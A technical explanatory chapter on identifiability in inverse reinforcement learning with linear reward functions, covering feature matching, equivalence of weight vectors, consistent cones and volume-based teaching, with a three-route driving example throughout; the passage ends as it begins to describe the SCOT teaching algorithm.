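# Identifiability and distance measures for linear reward functions

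## Linear reward functions and the data they are learned from

A linear reward function scores a situation by a weighted sum of its features. For a car journey, it might add a fixed amount for every kilometre of fast road and subtract a fixed amount for every toll, and the weights determine how the two trade off. People find these weights hard to write down, so reward learning tries to recover them from what people do, including the routes they drive, the options they prefer and the moments when they grab the wheel. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as their example. A driver balances speed, following distance, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. Although both could drive competently, they doubted that they could assign weights to these features.

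### States, policies and features

Most of the theory uses a Markov decision process, a model of acting over time under uncertainty. It has a set of states (such as where a car is), a set of actions (such as which way to turn) and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The remaining parts are a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ and a reward function R. Reward learning starts from the same model without R.

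A policy π assigns a probability to each available action in each state. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, determines how much later rewards count. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The return of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher return.

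The linear assumption concerns R. A feature map φ turns a state into a list of k numbers, a weight vector w holds one number per feature, and the reward is R(s) = w·φ(s), which is short for w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s). The map can equally take a state and an action, or a whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Summing the features over time in the same way as the rewards gives the feature expectation of a policy, μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)], where the expectation runs over the randomness in the policy and in the world. The return then follows in two lines:

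E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)]

= w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

The weights come out of the expectation because they are the same at every step and in every random outcome. Two policies with the same μ therefore earn the same return whatever the weights are. A policy for a city with a million junctions may be a table with a million rows, but if the reward has two features, the policy affects the return only through the two entries of μ.

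For example, a driver can cross a city by three routes and cares about two features, kilometres of fast road and kilometres of scenic road. There is no discounting, so a route's feature totals are also its feature expectation. The driver's true weights, w*, are (1,1).

| Route | Fast road (km) | Scenic road (km) | Return under w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 4 |

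Route B has the highest return, by one unit. Policies can also be random. A driver who tosses a coin each morning to choose between A and C has feature expectation (2,2), halfway between (4,0) and (0,4), and a return of 4. Mixing policies always averages their feature expectations, so the feature expectations an agent can achieve form a convex set, here the triangle with corners A, B and C.

### Why linear, and at what price

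Linear reward functions are appealing partly because they are easy to read. Anyone can see from w = (1,1) that the driver would trade a kilometre of fast road for a kilometre of scenery, and can object if that is wrong. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) builds on this legibility with a procedure for non-experts. The user lists objectives for a task (avoid traffic, avoid tolls) and asks why each one matters until the list reaches fundamental ones (less time, less cost). These are then given measurable stand-ins, such as trip duration in seconds and trip cost in dollars. After that, the procedure fits weights by asking the user which of two trajectories is better.

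Once the features are fixed, "B is at least as good as A" is a linear inequality in w, which divides weight space along a hyperplane through the origin. The weights that satisfy a set of these inequalities form a convex region, which standard optimisation methods can search efficiently when fitting the reward. If the reward is nonlinear in its parameters, the region can have almost any shape.

Linearity in the weights is also a weaker restriction than it sounds, because the features may be any function of the state. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) calls the assumption "not restrictive" for this reason. Abbeel and Ng note that with one feature for every state-action pair, a linear reward can represent any reward function. But each feature adds a weight to learn, and the amount of data required grows with the number of weights. In practice the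 assumption requires a fairly short list of features, known in advance, that covers everything the person cares about. If the fast roads in the example charge tolls and the list omits tolls, a driver who hates paying will look like a driver who dislikes speed. Each feature's weight must also be constant, so the fourth kilometre of scenery is worth as much as the first unless someone adds a feature for having seen enough. Small omissions do limited harm. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward departs slightly from w*·φ, their method's extra shortfall against the expert is at most proportional to the largest departure in any state.

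*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the features to be either hand-designed reward terms or pretrained representations, which are the internal numbers that a neural network has already learned to compute. Reward models for language models are also linear in their last step. In the usual design, which Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a language model processes a prompt and an answer, and a small linear layer turns the network's final hidden state into a single score. The hidden state corresponds to φ and the layer's coefficients correspond to w. Training normally adjusts the network along with the layer, so results about fixed features apply only to the last layer, with the network beneath it frozen.

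### What people do, as evidence about weights

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats most kinds of human feedback as choices from a set of options, whether or not anyone listed the options. Each option corresponds to something the robot could do. The kinds of feedback differ mainly in what the options are.

An optimal demonstration is a choice from everything the person could have done, so a driver who takes route B has passed over A and C. People make mistakes, so the usual model of a noisy demonstration gives each route a probability proportional to exp(return/λ), where the temperature λ measures the amount of randomness. At λ = 1, the driver in the example takes B about 58% of the time, and A and C about 21% each. In a pairwise comparison, the person sees two trajectories and picks one. The standard model of this choice, the Bradley-Terry model, applies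 the same exponential rule to two options.

A correction happens when someone pushes a moving robot off its course. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), the robot treats the resulting change in features as evidence about the weights. An imprecise push also changes features the person didn't mean to change, so one version of the update rule infers which single feature the person most probably meant to change and updates only that weight. An emergency stop is even sparser data, since the person only hits the off switch. Jeon and colleagues interpret it as a comparison in which the person preferred that the robot freeze in place rather than finish what it was doing.

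The scheme's weak point is the option set, which nobody observes for demonstrations. Suppose a driver takes route A. An observer who assumes that the driver knew all three routes will conclude that the driver values a kilometre of fast road at least twice as much as a kilometre of scenery, because otherwise B would be better than A. If the driver had never heard of B, the choice shows only that they value a kilometre of fast road at least as much as a kilometre of scenery. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that it is acceptable because nobody could show a person every possible trajectory anyway.

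### From inverse reinforcement learning to feature matching

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, when economists were already working on a closely related problem called dynamic discrete choice. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) find that the two fields started independently and arrived at much the same mathematics, including the exponential choice rule.

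Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and gave three algorithms for choosing one. The set is large, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. It always includes the zero vector, because under w = (0,0) every route earns nothing and B is as good as any other. As a heuristic, they preferred rewards in the set that make the observed policy outperform the alternatives by as much as possible, and a linear program can find such a reward.

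Abbeel and Ng went round the obstacle. If the aim is to drive as well as the expert, they argued, the learner can do without the right weights. Suppose it finds a policy π whose feature expectation lies within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. Then for every weight vector of length at most 1,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz, which bounds the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. The bound holds for every such w, including the true one, so feature matching does not require the learner to identify the true w.

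Their algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin falls to ε. In the example with three routes, suppose the expert takes B and the learner starts from A. The weights that best separate (3,2) from (4,0) point along (−1,2), and under them C is the best route. The weights that best separate (3,2) from both (4,0) and (0,4) point along (1,1), and under them B is best. The learner now matches the expert exactly and stops. It also seems to have found w*, but only by luck, because an expert with weights (3,2) would also have taken B and the run would have been identical.

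Abbeel and Ng tested the method both with and without a known reward. On grids of 128 by 128 cells with randomly drawn rewards, it needed only a few demonstrations to come close to the expert's return, far fewer than methods that copied the expert's actions directly. In a driving simulator, one of them demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that sought them. The learned policies appeared to reproduce all five styles, though this was judged by eye because the simulator had no true reward from which to compute a return. The learned weight on collisions was −0.077 for the nice style and 0.234 for the nasty one. The weights generally made sense, although the theory does not guarantee that they will.

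In theory, 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For k = 15 features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of ε = 1 on returns that can reach 10, this is about 19,000 trajectories. The simulator also had 15 features, but each style needed only one trajectory. The formula covers the worst case and poorly predicts how many demonstrations a typical task requires.

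Feature matching has a more serious limit: its guarantee covers only the environment where the expert acted. If roadworks close route B, no remaining policy has features (3,2), and the learner has to use weights instead. An expert with weights (3,2) would now take A, and one with weights (3,4) would take C, though both took B when it was open. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the general problem with a robot that crosses a city by copying an expert's turns. This robot can fail at the first intersection the expert never visited, whereas one that has learned to prefer high speed limits and few stop signs can plan a route from there. The largest published application of reward learning that Rawat and Rust know of is a Google Maps route-choice model with 360 million parameters. Researchers fitted it to 110 million trips, and it improved route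 quality by 16 to 24%.

Later methods therefore returned to the weights and used different principles to choose among them. Maximum margin planning, from 2006, requires the expert's policy to outscore other policies by a larger margin the more they differ from it. Ramachandran and Amir kept a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, from 2008, matches the expert's features and keeps the behaviour otherwise as random as possible, which again gives the exponential choice rule.

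A single demonstration of B is consistent with the weight vectors (1,1), (3,2), (3,4), (0,0) and infinitely many others, so a learner may settle on the wrong one. Even in this example, Euclidean distance is a poor guide to how wrong the learned vector is. The vector (3,1) is at distance 2 from w* = (1,1), and (3,2) is slightly further away, at about 2.24. Yet a car that maximises (3,2) takes B and loses no true return, while a car that maximises (3,1) takes A and loses one unit.

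## Which weight vectors count as equivalent

The weight vectors (3,2) and (1,1) both favour route B, so a learner that confuses them makes no error that affects driving in this city today. Before measuring how wrong a learned vector is, it helps to know which vectors the data could have distinguished and which differences between them change what the car will do.

### Identifiable and partially identifiable weights

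Given an environment, a feature map and a model of how people produce data, such as the exponential choice rule, each weight vector w determines a probability distribution P_w over the data a learner might receive. The weights are identifiable if P_w = P_w′ only when w = w′. They are partially identifiable if the weight vectors fall into sets that share a distribution, and some sets have more than one member. Unlimited data then determine which set contains w*, but not which member it is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls this division of reward functions into classes the invariance partition of the data source. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that if two rewards give the data the same distribution, no estimator can distinguish them from that data alone.

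A small sample creates a different kind of uncertainty. Suppose a noisy driver with weights (1,1) and temperature λ = 1 makes ten trips and takes B six times, A three times and C once. Under the exponential rule, the log of the ratio of two routes' frequencies estimates the difference between their returns. B's estimated return is therefore higher than A's by ln(6/3) ≈ 0.69 and higher than C's by ln 6 ≈ 1.79, and solving for the weights gives about (1.24, 0.97). More trips will bring the estimate closer to (1,1).

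Suppose the learner doesn't know λ. A driver with weights (2,2) and λ = 2 takes each route exactly as often as one with weights (1,1) and λ = 1, because only the ratio w/λ enters the rule. Observing more trips can't remove this ambiguity; only a different kind of data or an extra assumption can. In the extreme case, a driver who never errs takes B every morning, so trips after the first add no information.

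### Scale, constants and redundant features

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number. Under (10,10) the three routes have returns of 40, 50 and 40 instead of 4, 5 and 4, so the preferences between them stay the same. The number must be positive because a negative one would reverse all preferences and zero would make all returns equal.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change how policies rank if the task never ends. At γ = 0.9, an extra 1 per step adds 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to the return of every policy. If a feature has the same value in every state, its weight only adds such a constant, so the weight cannot be inferred from an agent's choices.

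In tasks that end, adding a constant to the reward can change which behaviour is best. Routes A and C are 4 km long and B is 5 km long. Under w* = (1,1) every kilometre is worth 1, so B is best only because it is longer. Subtracting 1 per kilometre reduces the total reward of all three routes to zero, and subtracting 2 makes B the worst.

When features are redundant, different weight vectors can give exactly the same reward in every state. Suppose the total length of the route is added as a third feature, so that the routes become (4,0,4), (3,2,5) and (0,4,4). The weights (1,1,0), (0,0,1) and (2,2,−1) now give identical rewards on every stretch of road. In general, let the feature matrix have one row per state and one column per feature. Multiplying it by w gives the reward in every state, so two weight vectors give the same reward exactly when their difference lies in the matrix's null space,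 the set of vectors whose product with the matrix is zero. In this example, the null space is the set of multiples of (1,1,−1).

The learner could not choose between the three vectors even if a person reported the exact reward of every state. But the first describes someone who likes both kinds of road, the second someone who cares only about distance, and the third someone who seems to dislike distance. Anyone who inspects learned weights to check whether they make sense should therefore remove redundant features first.

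### When shaping matters for linear rewards

Potential shaping is harder to spot. Take any function h of the state, called a potential, and add γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory, the additions cancel:

Σ γᵗ (γh(sₜ₊₁) − h(sₜ)) = −h(s₀)

Each later h(sₜ) appears once with a factor of γᵗ and once with −γᵗ, so it cancels, and only the starting state's term remains. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, the average of −h over starting states. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping therefore preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Adding a constant c is a special case, with h(s) = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. For tasks that end, Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero at terminal states. A non-zero constant potential violates that requirement, which is why adding a constant caused a problem in the example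 with three routes.

A shaped reward is usually no longer linear in the original features, so a learner that considers only rewards of the form w·φ will never propose it. Shaping creates ambiguity for a linear class only if some non-zero combination of the features, v·φ, equals γh(s′) − h(s) on every possible move. If the features depend only on the current state and action, the expected value of h(s′) replaces h(s′). When such a v exists, w and w + v rank all policies alike. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an equivalent test in terms of advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in the same state. A reward is a shaping term exactly when its advantage is zero under every policy, so if v·φ were the whole reward, the driver's choices would make no difference.

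The two road features pass this test. Routes A, B and C share a start and an end, and the example has no discounting, so a shaping term must add the same total to each. That requires 4v₁ = 3v₁ + 2v₂ = 4v₂. The first and last terms give v₁ = v₂. Substituting this into the middle term gives 4v₁ = 5v₁, so v must be zero.

A designer might add a feature for "progress towards the goal", equal to the distance now minus the discounted distance next: d(s) − γd(s′). This is a shaping term with h = −d. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the car starts 4 km from its goal. If it drives straight there at 1 km per step, the feature takes the values 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, and their discounted sum is 4. If it stays parked forever, the feature is 4 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.4 at every step, and the discounted sum is again 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4. A weight of 50 on progress therefore adds 200 to the return of every policy. This leaves the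 ordering of policies unchanged, so no demonstration from that starting point can reveal the weight.

If the feature drops the discount and becomes d(s) − d(s′), the car that drives straight to the goal collects about 3.44 and the parked car collects nothing. The weight then affects behaviour, so we can infer it from data. The ambiguity arises only when the feature's γ exactly matches the driver's.

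### Levels of equivalence

Two weight vectors can be equivalent for one purpose and not for another. The table lists levels of equivalence from finest to coarsest, assuming that rewards depend only on the state and that tasks never end. Under these assumptions, vectors that are equivalent at one level are also equivalent at every level below it. The last column uses the earlier example of two road features and three routes.

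| Level | Condition on w and w′ | Equivalent to (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Same reward everywhere | Their difference is in the null space of the feature matrix | Only (1,1) |
| Same optimal policies in every environment, whatever known task reward someone adds | Their rewards differ by a constant | Only (1,1) |
| Same ordering of policies in one environment | Their projections onto the span of feature differences are positive multiples of each other, or both zero | (c,c) for any c > 0 |
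| Same optimal policies in one environment | The same policies maximise w·μ and w′·μ | (c,c), (3,2), (3,4) and many more |

The second row comes from *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017). In that paper's setting, a person has an unknown reward θ that stays the same across tasks, such as courtesy towards pedestrians, and each task adds its own known reward R, such as a bonus for parking. The person maximises θ + R. Two rewards θ and θ′ are behaviourally equivalent if θ + R and θ′ + R have the same optimal policies for every environment and every R.

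Amin and colleagues prove that this happens if and only if θ and θ′ differ by a constant. A constant difference is sufficient because it shifts all returns equally. It is also necessary. With the task reward R = −θ′, a person with reward θ′ is indifferent between all policies. If θ − θ′ is not constant, a person with reward θ still prefers some state j to some state i. In an environment where someone in i can either stay there or move to j for good, this person strictly prefers to move, while the person with reward θ′ is indifferent. The same argument applies to linear rewards if the task reward uses the same features, and the condition becomes that (w − w′)·φ(s) has the same value in every state.

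In this setting, even the scale of the weights can be identified, because the task reward provides a fixed scale for comparison. If the task reward gives the driver 1.5 for taking A, then A earns more than B under (1,1), 5.5 against 5, but less under (2,2), 9.5 against 10. Shaping also leaves almost no ambiguity. A shaping term depends on the next state unless its potential is constant, so if rewards must depend only on the current state and work in every environment, the only shaping term allowed is a constant.

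### The ordering of policies

The third row follows from the fact that returns are linear in the weights. For any two policies,

return of π − return of π′ = w·(μ(π) − μ(π′))

Let D be the span of the differences μ(π) − μ(π′). Any weight vector w is the sum of its projection Pw onto D and a remainder perpendicular to D. The remainder has zero dot product with every difference, so it doesn't affect which policy is better. If Pw′ = cPw for some positive c, the difference in value between any two policies has the same sign under w and w′, so both vectors rank the policies the same way. If both projections are zero, all policies tie under both vectors.

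Conversely, suppose w and w′ rank all policies alike. Feature expectations form a convex set, so their differences form a convex set that is symmetric about zero and contains a small positive multiple of every vector in D. Therefore w·δ and w′·δ have the same sign for every δ in D. If Pw is not zero, let δ be what remains of Pw′ after subtracting its component along Pw. Then w·δ = 0 and w′·δ = ‖δ‖², so δ = 0 and Pw′ is a multiple of Pw. The multiple is positive because w·Pw > 0 and therefore w′·Pw > 0. If Pw is zero, every policy ties under w and hence under w′, so Pw′ is zero too.

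For the city with total length as a third feature, the differences from A are (−1,2,1) for B and (−4,4,0) for C. Both are perpendicular to (1,1,−1). The weight vectors (1,1,0), (0,0,1) and (2,2,−1) all project to (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) on the plane perpendicular to (1,1,−1).

With only the two road features, the differences span the whole plane and the projection changes nothing. Closing route B leaves only the direction (−1,1). The vector (1,1) then projects to zero, so it is equivalent to (5,5), (0,0) and (−1,−1). The vectors (3,2) and (3,1) gave different best routes while B was open, but they now project to (0.5,−0.5) and (1,−1) and give the same ranking.

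Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version, for rewards that need not be linear. Two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ by positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which changes how the reward depends on the next state but keeps its expected value. If a traffic light is green half the time, a reward of 2 for green and 0 for red is equivalent to a reward of 1 for either. Skalse and Abate also show that projecting a reward onto the subspace parallel to the set of occupancy measures, which record how often each policy makes each move, removes only shaping and redistribution. For linear rewards, feature expectations can replace occupancy measures and have far fewer dimensions.

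Restricting rewards to linear functions can only reduce ambiguity, sometimes greatly. If D is the whole of weight space, two vectors that rank policies alike in one city are positive multiples of each other, so they rank policies alike in every city with the same features. Without the restriction to linear rewards, agreement in one city does not guarantee agreement in another.

Choices give only weak evidence about the weights in some directions. Amin and colleagues show that if all options have the same dot product with some vector v, nobody can recover the weights along v. To measure how close an environment comes to this, they subtract the average feature vector from each option's and take the smallest singular value of the resulting matrix. This score reflects how much the options vary in the direction where they vary least, and their bound on the error in the weights is inversely proportional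 to it. The score is about 0.57 for the three routes and zero without B. With all three routes, the singular value in the direction of greatest variation is 4.04. The direction of least variation is close to (1,1), and the routes' total lengths differ by at most one kilometre.

### Picking one member of a class

A learner usually has to return a single reward, so it needs a convention for choosing one. Amin and colleagues set the reward of a reference state to zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) covers linear conditions in general, such as fixing the average reward over actions in each state. Such a condition selects one reward if exactly one shaping term satisfies it.

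A convention for choosing among general rewards may select one that is not linear in the features. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that for a noisy demonstrator, the log of each action's probability is a reward that explains the behaviour. For the driver with λ = 1, these logs are about −1.55, −0.55 and −1.55 for A, B and C, with the same gaps as the true returns of 4, 5 and 4. But no weights on the two road features produce them, because equal values for A and C force the weights to be equal, and B would then earn −1.94 instead of −0.55. This reward predicts the driver's choices perfectly, but it can't be read as weights on the road features.

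### Matching the data to the use

Skalse and colleagues treat both data sources and uses of the reward as functions of the reward, which can give the same result for different rewards. A data source is good enough for a use if any two rewards that produce the same data also give the same result in that use. They could therefore compare sources by working out exactly which changes to the reward leave the data from each source unchanged, given unlimited data and a correct model of the person.

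Comparisons with exponential noise and a known temperature λ are very informative. If people compare trajectory fragments of any length, the learner can recover the reward of every move by comparing that move with an empty fragment, which earns zero. The log-odds of the choice equal the move's reward divided by λ. If people compare only complete trajectories, the learner cannot detect potential shaping that has the same potential at every starting state. It can therefore learn the weight on progress from a comparison between a trip that starts 4 km from the goal and one that starts 10 km away, but not from a comparison between two trips that both start 4 km away. Noisy demonstrations leave all potential shaping undetermined, along with redistribution. Optimal demonstrations determine much less, because they cannot rule out any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal, and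 the ambiguity is larger still if the demonstrator shows only some of the optimal actions.

All of these are sufficient for computing an optimal policy in the same environment. Comparisons without noise may not be, because they show only which trip is better, whereas the rate of mistakes in noisy comparisons also shows by how much. Both (3,2) and (5,4) rank the completed trips B, then A, then C, so a person who never errs gives the same answers under either. But the optimal choice differs if the driver must choose between A and a road that leads to B with probability 0.7 and to C with probability 0.3, depending on a lift bridge. Under (3,2), A is better because it earns 12 and the road earns 11.5 on average. Under (5,4), the road is better because it earns 20.9 on average and A earns 20.

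Requiring only the same optimal policies is also a lenient standard. Reinforcement learning often fails to find the best policy, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering of policies. Suppose the true weights are (3,4), the learned weights are (3,2), and the car's planner fails to find B. The car then chooses A, which earns 12 under the true weights, when C would have earned 16. With the right ordering, it would have chosen C. Skalse and Abate show that noisy demonstrations that fit the assumed model always determine the ordering in the environment where people gave them. Optimal demonstrations do not in general determine it, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions.

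## The weights that make observed behaviour optimal

When a driver who never errs takes route B, an observer learns only that no other route would have been better. This rules out most weight vectors. Those that remain satisfy one linear inequality for each route the driver could have taken but didn't, and together they form a cone.

### One inequality for each action not taken

Suppose an expert follows a policy π. Let μ(s,a) be the expected discounted features from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, so that this course of action earns w·μ(s,a). If π is optimal from every state, its own action must earn at least as much as any alternative b:

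w·(μ(s,π(s)) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0

The converse also holds, so π is optimal if it satisfies all the inequalities. If any policy earns more than π, then so does some single change, in which the driver takes a different exit at one junction and follows π from there on. In a city with a million junctions and four exits from each, it is therefore enough to check three million inequalities instead of comparing π with all 4^1,000,000 policies. Ng and Russell proved this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and Brown and Niekum restate it for linear rewards.

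For a finite set of states, Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the theorem in matrix form:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_a holds the transition probabilities when the agent always takes action a, and P_π holds those under π. Multiplying R by the inverse matrix gives the expected sum of discounted rewards from each state under π, and the first bracket compares the transition probabilities under π with those under a. Replacing R with Φw, where Φ is the feature matrix, gives inequalities on the weights w. Computing them requires evaluating only π, without searching for a better policy.

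Each inequality restricts w to a half-space, one side of a hyperplane through the origin. If w and w′ satisfy all the inequalities, so do w + w′ and any positive multiple of w, which makes the set of solutions a convex cone. It always contains the zero vector. Brown and Niekum call this set the behavioural equivalence class of the policy, but "consistent cone" is a safer name because some of its members can lead to different behaviour.

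### The wedge for route B

Route B has features (3,2) and route A has (4,0), so B is at least as good as A when w·(−1,2) ≥ 0, which means 2w₂ ≥ w₁. Route C has (0,4), so B is at least as good as C when w·(3,−2) ≥ 0, which means 3w₁ ≥ 2w₂. Both conditions hold when a kilometre of scenery is worth between half and one and a half times as much as a kilometre of fast road. With w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₂ on the vertical, the weight vectors that satisfy both conditions fill a wedge from 26.6° to 56.3°. The true weights (1,1) lie inside it at 45°, as do (3,2) and (3,4). The vector (3,1), which makes A the best route, lies outside at 18.4°.

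The other two routes have wedges of their own, and the three together cover the plane.

| Route taken | Inequalities | Directions | Share of all directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | w₁ ≥ 2w₂ and w₁ ≥ w₂ | −135° to 26.6° | 45% |
| B | 2w₂ ≥ w₁ and 3w₁ ≥ 2w₂ | 26.6° to 56.3° | 8% |
| C | 2w₂ ≥ 3w₁ and w₂ ≥ w₁ | 56.3° to 225° | 47% |

B is a compromise that suits only a narrow range of trade-offs, so seeing someone choose it tells us a lot about their preferences. A suits anyone who strongly prefers fast roads, and also people who dislike scenic roads, or who dislike both kinds but dislike scenic roads more.

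Some inequalities are redundant, meaning that removing them leaves the cone unchanged. Suppose the city has a fourth route with 1 km of fast road and 2 km of scenic road. Preferring B to it requires 2w₁ ≥ 0, which is redundant because it is the sum of the two inequalities for B. If the fourth route had 2 km of fast road and 3 km of scenic road instead, preferring B would require w₁ ≥ w₂. That inequality is binding and would cut the wedge off at 45°.

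Most inequalities are redundant in practice. Brown and Niekum give an example with a grid of six cells and four actions in each. The top left cell is the goal, the cell next to it is grey, and the others are white. From the top right corner, the expert takes a detour to avoid the grey cell. Only two inequalities are needed: the white weight is at most zero, and the grey weight is at most 2.539 times the white one. The second comes entirely from the detour. Apart from the starting cell, the detour passes through three white cells before the goal and the direct path passes through the grey one. At γ = 0.9, the difference in discounted totals gives 1 + 0.9² + 0.9³ = 2.539. A demonstration that starts in the top right corner therefore determines the whole cone. Another demonstration from the same policy shows only that both weights are at most zero and that grey is no better than white, so the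 two could be equal.

Whether the set of consistent weights is convex depends on how much of the policy the observer knows. Suppose routes A and C both begin with a left turn and B with a right, and the observer sees a driver turn left but not where they go next. The left turn is optimal under weights (3,1), which make A best, and under (1,3), which make C best, but not under their sum, (4,4), which makes B best. The consistent set is the union of the wedges for A and C, which isn't convex. Amin and Singh's definition for observed trajectories allows for such a set, because a reward is consistent if at least one optimal policy agrees with everything the observer saw. Brown and Niekum avoid the problem because their teacher knows the full policy and can compute what would follow each alternative action.

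### The zero vector and the edges of the cone

Amin and Singh show that no number of further experiments can rule out the zero vector. A person who is indifferent between all options can happen to behave exactly like someone with real preferences, so a learner guaranteed to recognise the indifferent person would have to misjudge someone else. Amin and Singh therefore do not require a learner to identify constant rewards, or to recover scale or added constants. They call these ambiguities representational. They call the width of the wedge experimental unidentifiability, and observing people in new environments can reduce it.

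Brown and Niekum claim in their first proposition that any vector in the cone of the expert's policy incurs zero policy loss, which is the same quantity as regret, provided that its reward is not the same in every state. This would make the zero vector roughly the only bad member of the cone.

The vector (2,1) is a counterexample. It lies on the lower edge of the wedge, and its reward isn't constant, since a fast kilometre earns 2 and a scenic one earns 1. The returns are 8 for A, 8 for B and 4 for C. The vector is consistent with the driver's choice because B is optimal, but A is optimal too. A car that chooses A loses one unit under the true weights, and a car that chooses between A and B at random with equal probability loses half a unit on average. On the upper edge, (2,3) makes B and C tie at 12, with the same possible loss. Brown and Niekum derive the proposition directly from the definition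 of the cone, but that definition only guarantees that the expert's policy is optimal under w. Other policies may also be optimal under w, and they can be worse under w*. The claim does hold in the interior of the wedge, where B has a higher return than both alternatives.

Brown and Niekum, with two co-authors, later addressed the problem in *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020). Rewards on the boundary of the cone can make a policy optimal while making worse policies optimal too. The paper therefore replaces the cone with a set defined by strict inequalities, in which every action that is optimal for the person must earn strictly more than every action that is not. In the example this means 2w₂ > w₁ and 3w₁ > 2w₂, which excludes both edges and the zero vector. A tester can compute the inequalities once and check any robot's weights against them. A robot that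 passes is certain to act optimally in that environment, and the tester does not need to work out what the robot would do.

The test can fail a robot that would behave optimally. Suppose the fourth route has features (2,3), so that it ties with B at 5 under w*. A robot with weights (5,3) takes B, which scores 21 under those weights and is still optimal under w*. But the robot's weights give A 20 and the fourth route 19, and the test requires both of the person's best routes to beat A. Brown and colleagues present the condition as sufficient, not necessary, for this kind of alignment.

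How much the edges matter depends on how the learner picks a vector. A vector drawn at random from a wedge will almost never land on an edge. A linear program that looks for any consistent vector may well return one on an edge, because its solutions tend to lie at corners and edges. The wide-margin heuristic of Ng and Russell favours vectors further from the edges. Maximum likelihood does too, because a vector on the edge between A and B gives the observed choice a probability of at most one half.

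### Ties and the volume of the cone

When an expert demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state, the resulting pair of inequalities becomes an equation. Suppose the city has a second starting point with the same routes, except that B is closed. Under w*, A and C both earn 4 from there, so the driver takes A one day and C the next. The first trip implies that w₁ ≥ w₂ and the second that w₂ ≥ w₁, so the weights must be equal. This reduces the wedge to a line through the origin, made up of all multiples of (1,1), including the negative ones.

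This matters because researchers often measure the remaining ambiguity by the volume of the cone. The teaching algorithm in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) draws random points from a box whose coordinates run from −1 to 1, measures the share that falls inside the cone, and repeatedly adds the demonstration that reduces this share most. For the wedge of route B, the share is about 10%. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still defines ambiguity as volume, but inside a ball of radius 1, where the same wedge takes up 8%.

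A line has no area, so the measured ambiguity is zero after the two trips from the second starting point, and the algorithm stops. But the driver has not shown what to do from the first starting point, where B is open. The vector (−1,−1) is on the line. It gives B a return of −5 and the other two routes −4, so a car with these weights avoids B and loses one unit. The interior of the wedge for B fills a tenth of the box, but no vector in it loses anything. Brown and Niekum point out that with k features, a single tie brings the volume to zero but can leave a subspace of k − 1 dimensions open. The algorithm makes this problem worse by favouring ties, because nothing else reduces the volume as much.

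Even without ties, a small volume does not guarantee good choices when there are more than two features. A cone may be very thin in one direction and wide in the others, and the wide directions may contain weights that lead to bad choices. Volume is also hard to compute. In high dimensions, the exact calculation is intractable and random sampling becomes unreliable. If a cone fills a millionth of the box, 10,000 random points will usually miss it. The estimated volume is then zero, so further demonstrations cannot lower it.

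### Teaching by covering the half-spaces

Brown and Niekum's alternative, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), dispenses with volume. The teacher knows the true weights and wants the smallest set of demonstrations from which a learner can reconstruct the consistent cone. Every demonstration reveals some of the half-spaces that define the cone, so the task is an instance of set cover, the standard problem of covering a list of items with as few sets as possible. The algorithm has five steps:

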